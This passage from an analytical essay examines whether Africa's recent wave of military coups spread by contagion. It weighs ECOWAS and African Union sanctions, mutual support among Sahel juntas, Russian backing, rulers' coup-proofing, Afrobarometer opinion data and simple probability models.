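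Chad followed in April 2021. Its army was a central partner in Western counterterrorism, and neither the African Union nor the State Department penalised the officers who installed Mahamat Déby. The African Union cited Chad's internal insecurity. Singh considers this reason largely specious, because the African Union suspended Mali and Burkina Faso, which also faced insurgents.

According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, commentators warned right after Zimbabwe's coup that a mild response would embolden others. They made that prediction years before the wave, so it deserves more weight than an explanation devised afterwards. But Africa had no coup attempts in 2018, the year after Zimbabwe's coup, so if the example encouraged officers elsewhere, it did so slowly. Some observers suspected that the new tolerance of coups contributed to a brief, failed attempt in Gabon in 2019.

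An officer might also have drawn the narrower lesson that outsiders excused coups against ageing dictators and coups by armies they needed. A colonel in Mali who planned to remove an elected president in 2020 could not assume that outsiders would treat him as they had treated Zimbabwe's generals. Chad was a closer parallel for officers in Niger, which hosted about 800 American military personnel in early 2021.

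The African Union also kept enforcing its rule, suspending Mali, Guinea, Sudan and Burkina Faso within about a year, a record. Singh argues that suspension does a junta little harm, because membership brings diplomatic benefits but no money or protection. West African plotters could expect serious penalties only from ECOWAS and foreign donors.

### Sanctions on Mali

ECOWAS sanctioned Mali after the coup of August 2020, and by one estimate those measures cut the country's imports by as much as 30 percent. It imposed harsher sanctions in January 2022, after Goïta had seized power a second time and proposed to delay the return to democracy for five years. It froze the Malian government's assets at the regional central bank, banned much of the country's trade, and stopped land and air travel between Mali and the other members.

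Mali's junta held out against the sanctions. Guinea, by then also ruled by a junta, and Mauritania, which is not a member of ECOWAS, assured Mali that they would not enforce the embargo. Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal did enforce it, and meat became more expensive in both countries. The junta persuaded many Malians that ECOWAS and France were to blame for their hardship. ECOWAS lifted the sanctions in July 2022 without getting the concessions it had sought. The junta had passed an electoral law and promised elections in 2024, which it did not hold.

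Other officers could have learned from these events that ECOWAS would impose severe sanctions, or that a determined junta could outlast them. The dates don't fit either lesson neatly. Soldiers overthrew Burkina Faso's president in January 2022, about two weeks after the harshest measures against Mali, when fear of sanctions should have been greatest. The plotters may already have committed themselves, but in at least this case, punishing a neighbouring junta did not prevent a coup.

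ECOWAS treated other juntas more gently than Mali's. In Guinea it sanctioned only junta members, and it initially gave Burkina Faso only a warning. In 2022, Singh expected that ECOWAS leaders would probably not attempt measures as severe as those against Mali again.

### Threats against Niger

They did attempt it after Niger's coup in July 2023. ECOWAS went further than Singh had expected, imposing sanctions and threatening to return President Bazoum to power by force. But it never sent troops, and it lifted most of the sanctions in early 2024 with Tchiani still in power, so it achieved no more than Singh had expected. Africtelegraph's *Guinée-Bissau : la transition militaire prolongée jusqu'en 2028* describes the policy as a plain failure.

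Western governments also disagreed about how to respond. The United States took months to call the takeover in Niger a coup and apply Section 7008, partly because it had troops and bases there. France at first refused to withdraw its soldiers and ambassador, then agreed to withdraw them and ended its military cooperation with the junta.

Gabon's coup came five weeks into this standoff, but it is a poor test of whether the threats deterred officers, because Gabon does not belong to ECOWAS and its officers had no reason to expect the bloc to send an army. The bloc's remaining civilian-led countries are a better test. None of their governments fell to a coup until Guinea-Bissau's in November 2025, though this is weak evidence of deterrence because most countries go two years without a coup anyway.

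### How juntas helped each other

Mali and Burkina Faso pledged to support Niger's junta, and the three governments formed the Alliance of Sahel States in September 2023. They announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS, and they left a year later, according to the Institute for Security Studies. ECOWAS could then no longer punish them by suspending them. In December 2025, the alliance announced a joint force to fight terrorism. The following April, it raised the force's authorised strength from 5,000 to 15,000 troops, according to the United Nations' *Report on the activities of UNOWAS* (2026).

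This kind of help can spread coups even when plotters neither admire nor imitate earlier ones. If soldiers had not taken power in Guinea in 2021, its government might have enforced the embargo on Mali. Niger's junta would have faced ECOWAS without allies on its western border if soldiers had not taken power in Mali and Burkina Faso. Each coup made it easier for the next junta to survive, which raised *G* for anyone who expected such support.

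It is uncertain whether plotters expected such support. By July 2023 an officer in Niger could see that Guinea had helped Mali resist sanctions and that two neighbouring juntas might do the same for him. But the pledges to Niger came after its coup, and no evidence cited here shows that Tchiani had counted on them or discussed them in advance. The pledges clearly explain how his junta survived.

The same solidarity also works against officers who plot against a junta. When soldiers attacked key sites in Niamey on 29 August 2026, the alliance condemned the attempt as an effort to destabilise Niger, according to allAfrica's *Niger Junta Remains in Control After Attempted Coup* (2026). A plotter in Niger could expect hostile neighbours, so mutual support should discourage coups against the region's juntas as well as encourage coups against its civilian governments.

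### Russia and other patrons

Singh argues that Mali's junta might once have had to compromise with France, its main security partner, to keep foreign military help. Instead, it invited the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company with ties to the Kremlin, whose fighters began to arrive at the end of 2021. After the coup in Niger, Wagner praised the coup leaders. Russia warned ECOWAS not to intervene but did not formally endorse the coup.

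Wagner's fighters arrived in Mali more than a year after the 2020 coup and several months after the 2021 coup, so they protected officers who had already taken power. Later plotters elsewhere could reasonably hope for the same protection. Nick Watts of EuroDefence UK told Index on Censorship's *Africa’s appetite for coups grows as military leaders strengthen their grip* (2025) that Wagner had provided the means to remove governments that were too close to their former colonial rulers, but the timing in Mali is evidence against this.

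By 2026 Russian troops were fighting directly for a junta. That August, the mutineers attacked the air base in Niamey that houses the headquarters of the Africa Corps, a Russian paramilitary force. According to allAfrica's *Au pays* (2026), Russian soldiers flew drones and joined the fighting to retake the base. Like support from other juntas, Russian protection lowers *p* for plotters in a country Russia already guards and raises *G* for plotters who hope to ally their country with Russia.

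Juntas have also found money elsewhere. Chinese aid to Fiji rose from $23 million to $161 million after the country's 2006 coup. When the United States, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund paused economic assistance to Sudan after the 2021 coup, the United Arab Emirates offered $6 billion in long-term investment and a $300 million deposit in the central bank. Western penalties hurt most when a poor country had nowhere else to borrow, as was common in the 1990s.

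### Juntas that stay in power

Juntas used to leave power quickly. Ben Hammou calculated in November 2024 that soldiers who took power between 2002 and 2020 held it for a median of 22 days. For coups from 2021 onwards, the median was already over 1,000 days. Powell (2024) adds in *The Return of Military Regimes* that earlier coup leaders nominally handed power to a civilian, even when they planned to run for president themselves. None since 2021 had done even that. He and Mwita Chacha had also found that as many as half of the coups from 1990 to 2017 were followed within three years by a government that could be described as a democracy.

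The newer median is a minimum and mostly reflects how long ago the coups took place, because the juntas were still in office when Ben Hammou calculated it. The difference from 22 days is large enough to hold despite both problems, but officers could not have seen it at the start of the wave. In September 2021, Guinea's plotters had only a few months of the new pattern to observe. Niger's plotters had two years, and Madagascar's had four.

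The new rulers have stayed either by postponing elections or by winning them:

| Country | Coup | What the coup leader did next |
|---|---|---|
| Mali | 2020 and 2021 | Goïta promised elections for 2022 and has repeatedly postponed them |
| Chad | 2021 | Déby won a disputed election in May 2024 with more than 60 percent of the vote |
| Guinea | 2021 | Doumbouya won an election in December 2025 |
| Burkina Faso | September 2022 | Traoré promised civilian rule by July 2024, then extended the transition by five years |
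| Niger | 2023 | Tchiani became transitional president in 2025, which extends military rule to at least 2030 |
| Gabon | 2023 | Oligui Nguema won a disputed election in April 2025 with 90 percent of the vote |

Regional bodies have lifted penalties on juntas after elections. ECOWAS lifted its remaining sanctions on Guinea eleven days after Doumbouya took office as elected president on 17 January 2026 (Africa News Agency, *ECOWAS lifts all sanctions after successful democratic transition*, 2026). The African Union has readmitted Guinea and Gabon, although its rules barred their leaders from standing for election. Ben Hammou and Powell point out that Déby and Oligui Nguema faced virtually no consequences for breaking those rules.

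A coup that once brought a few weeks in office may now bring years of rule, followed by recognition, and this changes the prize for an ambitious officer more than any single decision about sanctions does. *G* has not grown in proportion to the number of days in power, since an officer who handed over quickly often kept much of his influence and avoided the dangers of governing. But even if longer rule only doubles *G*, from 1 to 2, the threshold falls from 50 to 33 percent, and sanctions that halve the prize only return the threshold to 50 percent.

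An officer who studies the juntas closely would also notice the risks of staying in power. Damiba lasted eight months before other soldiers removed him. In Niger, according to allAfrica, soldiers at the Termit garrison mutinied in 2025 over poor conditions and detained the senior officers who had flown in to negotiate. An officer who expects his own troops to turn on him should see less value in taking power.

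### The rescue of Benin's government

In December 2025, eleven days after Guinea-Bissau's coup, ECOWAS helped defeat a coup attempt in Benin, where Nigeria and other member states sent military help. At a summit that month, ECOWAS leaders praised the rapid intervention of the bloc's Standby Force, according to allAfrica's *Ecowas Cracks Down On Coups, Pushes Single Currency*. Agbakwuru's *ECOWAS cracks down on coups, warns Jammeh, reorders regional power structure* reports that they also said they were ready to use the force again to defend constitutional order.

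ECOWAS could intervene more easily in Benin than in Niger. Benin's president was free and much of his army was still fighting for him, so foreign troops could join the stronger side. In Niger, the presidential guard was holding Bazoum, and an invasion would have meant war against a whole army and perhaps its allies. The difference teaches plotters to act quickly, because outside forces may have no one left to rescue if the plotters capture the president and win over the other commanders within hours.

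Benin's example could still deter officers who doubt they can win so quickly. If a coup is a coordination game, as Singh argues, even a small foreign force could matter, because undecided commanders may stay loyal if they know help is coming. But one rescue is not yet a standing threat like that of French troops, which reportedly deterred plotters after Gabon's coup of 1964.

Guinea-Bissau's officers had already taken power, and ECOWAS treated them differently. At the December summit it rejected their transition plan, authorised protection for political leaders and threatened targeted sanctions. The Associated Press' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026) reports that nearly a year later, on 26 November 2026, the junta postponed that December's elections until November 2028. ECOWAS expressed deep concern, urged the junta to reconsider and offered to help with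 the practical obstacles the junta had cited. Xinhua's *ECOWAS urges Guinea-Bissau to reconsider political transition extension* (2026) mentions no sanctions.

ECOWAS spent much of 2026 on jihadist violence and its relations with the countries that had left. Its *Final Communique* (2026) from the July summit lists a chief negotiator with the Alliance of Sahel States. The same summit endorsed a plan for a 1,650-soldier brigade within the Standby Force, to be fully operational in July 2027, but the brigade's purpose is counterterrorism. The region's defence chiefs were still discussing the brigade's funding and equipment in November, according to ECOWAS (2026).

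The African Union continues to suspend new juntas. It suspended Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau while readmitting Gabon and Guinea, so the number of suspended countries stayed at six, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *AU summit 2026*. An officer who studied these decisions would expect his country to be suspended after a coup and readmitted once he had won an election.

### Contagion or a changed world

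Researchers largely agree that coup leaders now face weaker penalties, but they disagree about whether this makes coups contagious. Singh thinks the norm against coups has eroded but calls contagion a myth. The Africa Policy Research Institute's *Military Power Grab in West Africa* attributes much of the juntas' survival in power to new great-power rivalries, which gave them opportunities that earlier plotters lacked. On this account, which resembles Miller and colleagues' view, officers in several countries responded separately to the same change.

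Ben Hammou and Powell reply that officers discover how much the world will tolerate by watching what happens to other coup leaders. The disagreement is partly over the word, but the definition of contagion used here, that *p*₁ exceeds *p*₀, gives different answers for different causes of impunity:

| Why a plotter in Niger expects a light penalty | Would he expect it if Mali's coups had never happened? | Contagion? |
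|---|---|---|
| Russia and China offer support to any new junta | Yes, if he already knew it | No |
| Tolerance had grown, but he learned of it from the treatment of Mali's junta | No | Yes |
| ECOWAS used up its will to impose sanctions on Mali | No | Yes |
| Mali's junta will help him resist sanctions | No | Yes |

Singh's account of the Mali sanctions belongs in the third row. He argues that ECOWAS was unlikely to punish the next junta as severely because it had failed with Mali's. If he is right, and if plotters noticed, Mali's coups increased the risk of coups elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion about contagion. By the same mechanism, Mali's coups might have made later ones less likely if ECOWAS had forced Goïta from power.

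A test that scored each junta by its treatment abroad could help to separate the two explanations. A general change in world politics should affect most vulnerable countries at about the same time, whereas lessons from a particular junta should matter most to officers who could expect similar treatment. If officers were learning from Mali, for instance, coup risk should have risen more in ECOWAS countries than outside the bloc when the sanctions on Mali collapsed.

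The few cases available show no such shift. Ben Hammou and Powell count eleven successful African coups from 2020 to 2025. Six came before ECOWAS lifted its sanctions on Mali in July 2022, four of them in ECOWAS countries, and five came afterwards, three of them in ECOWAS countries. The bloc's share barely changed, and coups became less frequent, with six in the first 23 months and five in the next 41. However, eleven coups are too few to rule out an effect, and several of the most vulnerable countries already had juntas by July 2022.

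A larger study would also have to account for how outsiders choose whom to punish. They tend to spare popular coups and useful allies, and the conditions that make one coup popular may also exist in neighboring countries. Section 7008 offers a partial solution because it ties the aid cut to whether the ousted leader was "duly elected". Researchers could compare what happened after coups that narrowly met or missed that criterion. The comparison would be imperfect, since the State Department can decline to call an event a coup.

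Evidence from the plotters would be more direct. Court records or seized messages might show that they had moved money abroad to protect it from sanctions, or had approached Moscow or a neighbouring junta before they acted. The West African officers whom Singh interviewed described their plans as a domestic matter. But the Ghanaian coups that *Seizing Power* focuses on took place before the Lomé Declaration, when a successful plotter faced few foreign penalties.

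## How governments and citizens next door react

When soldiers seize power, rulers in neighbouring countries learn of it as soon as their own officers do, and may take more precautions against a coup. Ben Hammou and Powell argue in allAfrica that one successful coup may therefore make another less likely.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute compares coups to rabies. Animals can pass the disease to people, but few people catch it, because the symptoms are obvious and people keep away from sick animals. The low number of human cases therefore does not mean that a bite is harmless.

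If rulers' precautions completely offset the temptation that a foreign coup creates, *p*₁ equals *p*₀. By the definition used here, there is then no contagion, only a demonstration effect that rulers have blocked. The distinction matters because coup attempts would increase if rulers relaxed these precautions.

### How precautions could hide new plots

In the earlier example, police normally broke up half of all plots. When a coup abroad increased plotting by 50 percent, they had to break up two thirds to keep attempts from rising. More generally, if police usually break up a share *f* of plots and plotting increases by a proportion *r*, they must break up a share 1 − (1 − *f*)/(1 + *r*) to keep the number of attempts the same.

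| Usual share of plots broken up | Share needed if plotting rises 10% | If it rises 25% | If it rises 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 28% | 40% |
| 50% | 55% | 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 82% | 84% | 87% |

Security services that already catch most plots need to improve only slightly to offset a 50 percent increase in plots, while those that catch one in ten would have to catch four in ten. So if precautions are hiding contagion, it should be easiest to see in countries with weak security services. None of the seven country features that Miller and colleagues tested measured how well a government detects plots.

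The inspection game, a simple model from game theory, gives a reason to think that extra prevention could match the extra temptation to plot, or even outweigh it. Each month an officer decides whether to plot, and a ruler decides whether to keep a close guard. Guarding lowers the ruler's payoff by *c*. An unguarded plot becomes a successful coup, which lowers his payoff by *D*, while a guarded plot fails before anyone acts openly. As before, the officer gains *G* if he succeeds and loses *L* if he fails.

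A ruler who always kept a close guard would waste money, because the officer would never plot, but if he never kept one, the officer would always plot. The game is in equilibrium when the chance of a plot is *c*/*D* and the chance of a close guard is *G*/(*G* + *L*), because each side then does equally well with either choice.

Suppose the ruler loses a tenth as much by guarding as he would in a coup, and the officer has as much to gain as to lose. The officer then plots in 10 percent of months, the ruler guards in half of them, and a coup attempt occurs in 5 percent. If a popular junta abroad doubles the officer's gain, *G*, the ruler guards in 67 percent of months, the officer still plots in 10 percent, and attempts fall to 3.3 percent. In this model, a coup abroad that makes power more attractive reduces open attempts, which would fit the negative effect that Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán found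 in Latin America.

In the model, the ruler knows how tempted his officers are and adjusts at once. If adjusting actually takes him several weeks, coup attempts should rise during those weeks and then fall. Miller and colleagues' shortest window was a year, which is too long to separate the rise from the fall.

The offsetting argument also needs a reason why protests spread, since rulers see protests abroad too and have time to prepare. The most likely reason is that a ruler can arrest or transfer a few dozen officers but not a crowd of protesters.

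### New guards and rival armies

Rulers can choose from several precautions, which affect different parts of the plotter's choice and take very different amounts of time.

| Precaution | Effect on the plotter's choice | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests and purges | Remove plotters and raise *L* for the rest | Days |
| Moving commanders to new posts | Lowers *p*, because officers lose touch with troops they trust | Days |
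| Pay rises | Lower *G*, because loyalty pays better | Weeks or months |
| Counterbalancing with rival armed forces | Lowers *p*, because plotters must defeat or win over more than one force | Often years |

Any of these measures can also backfire. An officer who expects to lose his post in a purge has less reason to stay loyal and may attempt a coup before he is removed. If a coup in a neighbouring country prompted the purge, his coup would count as contagion even though he imitated nobody.

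Miller and colleagues tested counterbalancing, the slowest of these precautions. They measured it by the effective number of ground forces, 1/Σ*s*ⱼ², where *s*ⱼ is force *j*'s share of the country's ground troops. A country with a single army scores 1, one with two equal forces scores 2, and one with four fifths of its troops in the army and one fifth in a separate guard scores 1.47.

They found that when an additional 10 percent of a region's countries had coups each year, the effective number of forces in a country rose by 0.098, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. The link was clearest over five years. A country with a single army would see an increase of this size if it moved a little under 5 percent of its troops into a separate force. But an additional 10 percent would mean a great many coups. A single coup over five years in a region of 25 countries would raise the effective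 number by only about 0.008.

Miller and colleagues then checked whether this reaction could be hiding contagion. Countries with more separate forces did not have fewer coup attempts or fewer successful coups. When they repeated their main regressions using only countries that had not changed their forces in the previous two years, the estimated effect of coups abroad was essentially the same. They concluded that counterbalancing probably does not explain why they found no evidence of contagion.

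However, Powell (2017) cites at least five studies, including one of his own, which found that counterbalancing prevents coups. The results may conflict because the rulers in most danger build the most rival forces, which can hide a real benefit when researchers compare countries. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that sophisticated coup-proofing stopped runs of repeated coups and gave rulers more time, but that the general risk of a coup stayed high. A rival force can also carry out the coup itself, as Niger's presidential guard did.

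Even if counterbalancing does nothing, the check by Miller and colleagues doesn't rule out the faster precautions. A government that didn't restructure its forces may still have arrested officers, moved commanders or raised pay. After the 2009 coup in Honduras, Ecuador began organising civil society groups to resist a similar coup, a precaution that a count of armed forces wouldn't record.

Rulers also learn about counterbalancing from each other. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster (2015), in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer Group Effects*, studied 145 states from 1976 to 2005. They argue that finding the right precautions by trial and error is too dangerous for a ruler, and they cite Patrick McGowan's figures for West African leaders between 1960 and 2004. About 19 percent of those leaders lost their lives when they fell from power or later, 23 percent went into exile and 29 percent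 were arrested.

Böhmelt and colleagues' model resembles the spatial lag model described earlier, but it measures exposure to other countries' rival forces rather than to their coups. They tried two kinds of peer group. The first linked all non-democracies, and the second linked countries that had both experienced coups, more strongly if their latest coups were closer in time. Rulers followed countries with a similar history of coups, but not non-democracies in general. The model had a separate baseline for each country and each year, so a worldwide trend towards larger guards can't explain the result.

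The study is good evidence that endangered rulers watch one another, but it does not test whether they react to a particular coup. It also suggests that counterbalancing is too slow to stop a copycat coup that follows within weeks. When the structure of a country's forces departed from its usual pattern, about 74 percent of that difference typically remained a year later.

### Arrests after coups nearby

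Governments can make arrests quickly enough to stop a copied coup. *Will Turkey's coup attempt prompt others nearby?* (Curtis Bell and Jonathan Powell, Good Authority, 2016) reports nearly 250 cases in sub-Saharan Africa between 1960 and 2012 in which rulers justified purges and arrests by claiming to have uncovered a coup plot. The rulers usually presented no evidence.

After three months without a coup attempt in the region, the next three months had an average of 1.43 arrest episodes. The average was 1.38 after one attempt and 1.91 after three or more. A single attempt was therefore not followed by extra arrests, which is a problem for the argument that arrests offset a coup's effect on officers elsewhere in the region. If every coup tempts officers but rulers react only to a cluster, arrests can't be hiding the effect of an isolated coup.

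The difference after three or more attempts is 0.48 episodes. Even if every extra episode stopped a real coup attempt, that would be about one prevented attempt for every six attempts abroad. Arrests in the first three months could therefore hide a modest amount of contagion, but they could hide a large amount only if they also deterred many plotters who were never caught.

Bell and Powell's comparison has the same weakness as the early studies of contagion, because their article describes no control for the time period. The averages are also hard to match with the total, since 250 episodes over 53 years is about 1.2 every three months, which is lower than all three averages. The averages may be estimates from a model or be based on a different way of counting episodes.

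The events of spring 2009 look more like a reaction. In the five weeks after a coup in Madagascar, governments in Cameroon, Togo, Lesotho, Guinea, Ethiopia and Kenya announced that they had foiled plots. No government in sub-Saharan Africa had made such an announcement in the previous six months. The average rate is about half an announcement every five weeks, so six is far more than chance would produce, although Bell and Powell presumably chose this example because it was striking. Guinea's government was itself a junta that had taken power a few months earlier.

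If rulers invent a plot after a coup abroad, the arrests that follow show only that the coup frightened them. Two days after Turkey's failed coup in July 2016, armed dissidents in neighbouring Armenia seized a police station and took hostages. They posed no credible threat to the government, but observers called the attack a coup. The authorities blocked social media, suspended news broadcasts and arrested political opponents across the country. Bell and Powell think Turkey's coup changed how the government and the press saw the crisis.

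The press can also distort the data directly. Editors who have just covered one coup may give more space to a rumoured plot next door, so a dataset may include a plot it would otherwise have missed. *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups* (Ben Hammou et al., 2023) examines Syria, Saudi Arabia and Jordan and warns that apparent differences between countries may reflect how Western scholars study them. Secretive monarchies could have many more plots than the records show.

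### Responses and coincidences

Jordan and Saudi Arabia are still the best historical example of rulers keeping a coup with appeal abroad from spreading to their own countries. Their monarchies survived the plots of Nasser's era. According to Good Authority, the region's monarchies adopted many coup-proofing measures after Egypt's 1952 coup, and Jordan arrested several people on charges it may have fabricated. The United States and Britain helped the monarchies resist plots.

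But the monarchies also had other reasons to guard against their armies, such as ambitious officers and foreign-backed opponents. Showing that the Egyptian coup caused a particular purge or the creation of a new guard unit would require records linking that measure to events in Cairo.

Within a day of Gabon's coup in August 2023, President Paul Biya of neighbouring Cameroon announced a major reshuffle of senior defence officials. On the day of the coup, Rwanda's President Paul Kagame approved the retirement of 12 generals, 89 other commissioned officers, 86 non-commissioned officers and hundreds of contract soldiers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute presents both moves as efforts to keep coups from spreading.

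Cameroon is the more convincing case of a reaction to the coup in Gabon. It borders Gabon, and a president can replace a few officials by decree in an afternoon. Rwanda was probably preparing its announcement before the coup, because a government can hardly choose several hundred people for retirement in a few hours. Kagame had also replaced his defence minister and army chief a few months earlier, so the retirements may be part of a longer reorganisation. He could still have timed the announcement in response to the coup.

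We can estimate how often such a coincidence would happen by chance. If each of about fifty African governments carries out one major military reshuffle a year, on a random date, each has about a 0.5 percent chance of doing so in a given two-day period. Across all fifty, the expected number of reshuffles in that period is 0.27, so roughly one coup in four would coincide with a reshuffle somewhere on the continent. For Gabon's three neighbours alone, the expected number is less than 0.02. A reshuffle in Cameroon is therefore much harder to attribute to chance than one in Rwanda. If some other distant country had acted that day, observers might have mentioned it instead of Rwanda.

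Soon after Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe in November 2017, Uganda's President Yoweri Museveni announced a pay rise for soldiers. Many observers had expected Museveni to be the next long-serving president to fall. The timing suggests he was responding to the coup, though only budget papers from before that month could show whether the rise was already planned.

Rulers also reorganise their forces because of suspected plots at home. In September 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Nigeria's military intelligence reportedly uncovered a plot against President Bola Tinubu. The army denied the report, but Tinubu carried out a sweeping shake-up of the armed forces soon afterwards. If a neighbouring government had fallen that week, the shake-up would have looked like a reaction to events abroad.

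Three months after the reported plot, Nigeria helped Benin's government defeat a coup attempt. Nigeria provided air support and France helped with intelligence, according to International IDEA's *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations* (2025). A government that helps defeat a coup next door protects its neighbour and also denies its own officers a successful example.

### Public opinion after Guinea's coup of 2008

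Citizens also see foreign coups, and their reaction could encourage or discourage plotters at home. Officers who expect cheering crowds may think other commanders will join them, and a popular junta is harder to remove. If a coup abroad turned people against military rule, plotters would be less likely to succeed.

Osaki and Shoji had a rare chance to measure this because Afrobarometer, which regularly surveys public opinion across Africa, happened to be interviewing people in Mali and Liberia in December 2008, the month of a coup in neighbouring Guinea. Early on 23 December, Guinea's government announced the death of President Lansana Conté, who had ruled for 24 years. About five hours later, Captain Moussa Dadis Camara declared on state radio and television that the army had taken power.

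Osaki and Shoji compared 1,197 people interviewed in the nine days before the coup with 701 interviewed on or after the day of the coup. Nobody could have scheduled the interviews around Conté's death. If the two groups were otherwise alike, any difference in their answers should come from news of the coup.

They combined three questions into an index of support for democracy. It was 0.228 standard deviations higher among people interviewed after the coup, with a 95 percent margin of error from about 0.12 to 0.34. All three questions moved in the same direction:

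| Question | Scale | Change after the coup |
|---|---|---|
| Whether democracy is preferable to any other kind of government | 1 to 3 | +0.10 |
| Whether to choose leaders through regular, open and honest elections | 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
| Whether to approve if "the army comes in to govern the country" | 1 to 5 | −0.24 |

The change in the last row is equivalent to one person in four moving one step towards disapproval. Average support for army rule was already low, at 2.3 in Mali and 1.9 in Liberia.

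The result held up well to checks. The index showed no trend in the days before the coup, rose by nearly 0.2 immediately afterwards and was about 0.3 higher a week later. Osaki and Shoji found an effect of 0.213 using only interviews within six days of the coup, and 0.179 using only those within three days. The effect also remained when they allowed for differences between religions or between interviewers, so Christmas is unlikely to explain it.

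The people interviewed before and after the coup were less alike than the groups in a true experiment. In the earlier group, 24 percent had completed secondary school as their highest level, compared with 10 percent in the later group, probably because more of the earlier interviews took place in Liberia, where people had more schooling. Osaki and Shoji therefore compared people within the same region and controlled for education. Leaving out regions that had interviews only before or only after the coup barely changed the estimate.

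The effect was about the same for people with and without a television or radio, and for people near Guinea and far from it. Osaki and Shoji take this as a sign that the reaction was general, but if news of the coup was the cause, people with better access to news should have reacted more. Word of mouth could have spread the news to everyone within days, or something else may have changed in late December. The survey had no question about whether people had heard of the coup.

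Osaki and Shoji think people became more supportive of democracy because they feared a coup in their own country. They infer this by ruling out other explanations and did not measure the fear directly. For instance, expectations about the economy did not change, and people could not yet know how badly Camara would govern.

They suggest that such reactions could explain why studies find no contagion or even a negative effect, since plotters would have less public support after a coup nearby. They also suggest that governments may be wasting money on extra coup-proofing at such times. Their survey can't test either idea, because it contains no information about plots or coups. The change in opinion also didn't give Mali lasting protection. Its army seized power in 2012, and crowds in Bamako cheered the soldiers who did so again in 2020.

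### The rise in support for army rule

Afrobarometer's surveys over a longer period suggest the opposite. They ask whether people approve or disapprove of the army coming in to govern, the same question Osaki and Shoji used. According to allAfrica, less than 11 percent of people in Benin supported army rule in the round that ended in 2013. The figure rose to 19 percent by 2021 and has since reached about a third.

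Most people in Africa still reject army rule, but many would accept a coup under certain conditions. In its 2021 to 2023 round, which covered 39 countries, Afrobarometer began asking people whether the armed forces "should never intervene in the country's political process" or may legitimately "take control of the government when elected leaders abuse power".

*Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports that 66 percent of people reject military rule, yet 54 percent would support a takeover if elected leaders abused their power. Among people aged 18 to 25, 58 percent would support one under that condition. In Madagascar, more than 60 percent said in 2024 that they would accept this kind of intervention. Soldiers ousted the country's president the following year.

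The two answers are compatible, because a person can want soldiers to remove a president without wanting them to govern. The 2024 to 2025 round also included a question linking military intervention to the return of civilian rule. In the 22 countries with data, Yekple and Mitkov found that most people who accept intervention expect the army to hand power back, so rising approval of coups does not necessarily mean rising approval of juntas that stay in power.

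The trend in Benin does not contradict Osaki and Shoji, because their method excludes slow changes. People interviewed a few days apart live under the same government, with the same prices and level of violence, but all of these can change over twelve years. Suppose support for army rule rises by two percentage points a year because people are losing patience with elected leaders. Suppose also that each coup abroad cuts support by five points, and that half of the remaining effect fades every month. After six months, less than 0.1 points of the cut would remain. Even with one coup abroad every year, support would be about 20 points higher after ten years.

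People may also judge a junta differently once they have watched it govern. In December 2008, Malians and Liberians knew only that soldiers had taken power. By 2025, people in Benin had seen Goïta and Traoré become popular in much of the region for defying France and ECOWAS. If that popularity increased support for army rule in Benin, earlier coups did influence opinion there, but too slowly to show up in a nine-day comparison. But support had already risen by 8 of the roughly 22 points by 2021, when the wave had barely begun, so foreign juntas probably don't explain the whole increase.

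Neither set of surveys shows that public opinion causes coups. Corrupt or repressive government can both make citizens more tolerant of a coup and give officers a reason to stage one. In Guinea and Mali, more than half of the public would accept a takeover if leaders abused power, but so would more than half in Togo, Tanzania and Côte d'Ivoire, where no coup succeeded between 2020 and 2025. Mali's first coup of the wave came before Afrobarometer asked this question, so Malians' answers may be a result of the coup. People living under a junta may also hesitate to criticise it to an interviewer.

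Plotters also need the support of other commanders much more than they need a majority of voters. The soldiers who attacked the Beninese president's residence in December 2025 complained of insecurity in the north and the exclusion of opposition candidates from coming elections. Many Africans tell interviewers that such failures would justify a coup, and about a third of Benin's people supported army rule outright. But the attempt failed because enough of the army stayed loyal and had foreign help.

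## Whether the coups of 2020 to 2023 were copied

Plotters attempted nine coups worldwide from February 2021 to February 2022, according to *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, compared with an average of 3.7 a year since the Cold War. Singh nevertheless attributes the cluster to coincidence, and a short calculation shows how unlikely that coincidence would be.

### Nine attempts in a year

In the Poisson model described earlier, attempts are independent and occur at a steady average rate of *λ* a year. The chance of exactly *k* attempts in a year is then e^(−*λ*)*λ*ᵏ/*k*!. With *λ* = 3.7, the chance of eight or fewer attempts is 98.6 percent, so the chance of nine or more is 1.4 percent.

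That is the chance for a single year chosen in advance. Over thirty years, the chance that at least one year has nine or more attempts is 1 − 0.9863³⁰, or about one in three. Singh's twelve months also run from February to February, and observers would have noticed nine attempts in any twelve-month period. If the twelve months can start on any day, the chance rises to about three in four, by a standard approximation.

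However, the rate of coups has not been steady. Chin and Kirkpatrick's counts, given earlier, work out to 6.8 attempts a year from 1990 to 2001 and only 2.9 a year from 2002 to 2019. The cluster looks more unusual beside the quieter period:

| Assumed rate and period | Nine or more in a given year | In at least one calendar year | In any twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 a year for thirty years | 1.4% | 34% | 75% |
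| 2.9 a year for twenty years | 0.3% | 6% | 22% |

Repeated coups also inflate the total. Sudan had two attempts within five weeks, and Mali's 2021 coup continued a struggle that began in 2020. If Sudan is counted once and Mali is left out, seven attempts remain. With an average of 3.7 attempts a year, the chance of seven or more in a given year is 8 percent. This correction favors Singh's argument slightly too much, because the average of 3.7 also includes repeated coups.

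Chance can therefore explain the worldwide total fairly well. It explains the African total less convincingly. By the earlier estimate, the probability of seven successful coups there in 28 months was about 1 percent, without adjusting for the period having been chosen after the coups occurred. If the risk in Africa did rise, copying or conditions shared by several countries could have caused the increase.

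### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | If coups were contagious | If they had shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Risk rises after a coup abroad, once officers have seen how it went | Coups follow local triggers or a common shock, whether or not there was a recent coup abroad |
| Plotters' words and plans | Some mention a foreign coup, or contact with its leaders, before they act | They concern local grievances and local units |
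| Countries hit | Those most exposed to earlier coups, including some that were otherwise at low risk | Those with the most risk factors |
| Countries spared | Those with little exposure or good defences | Those with few risk factors, however exposed |

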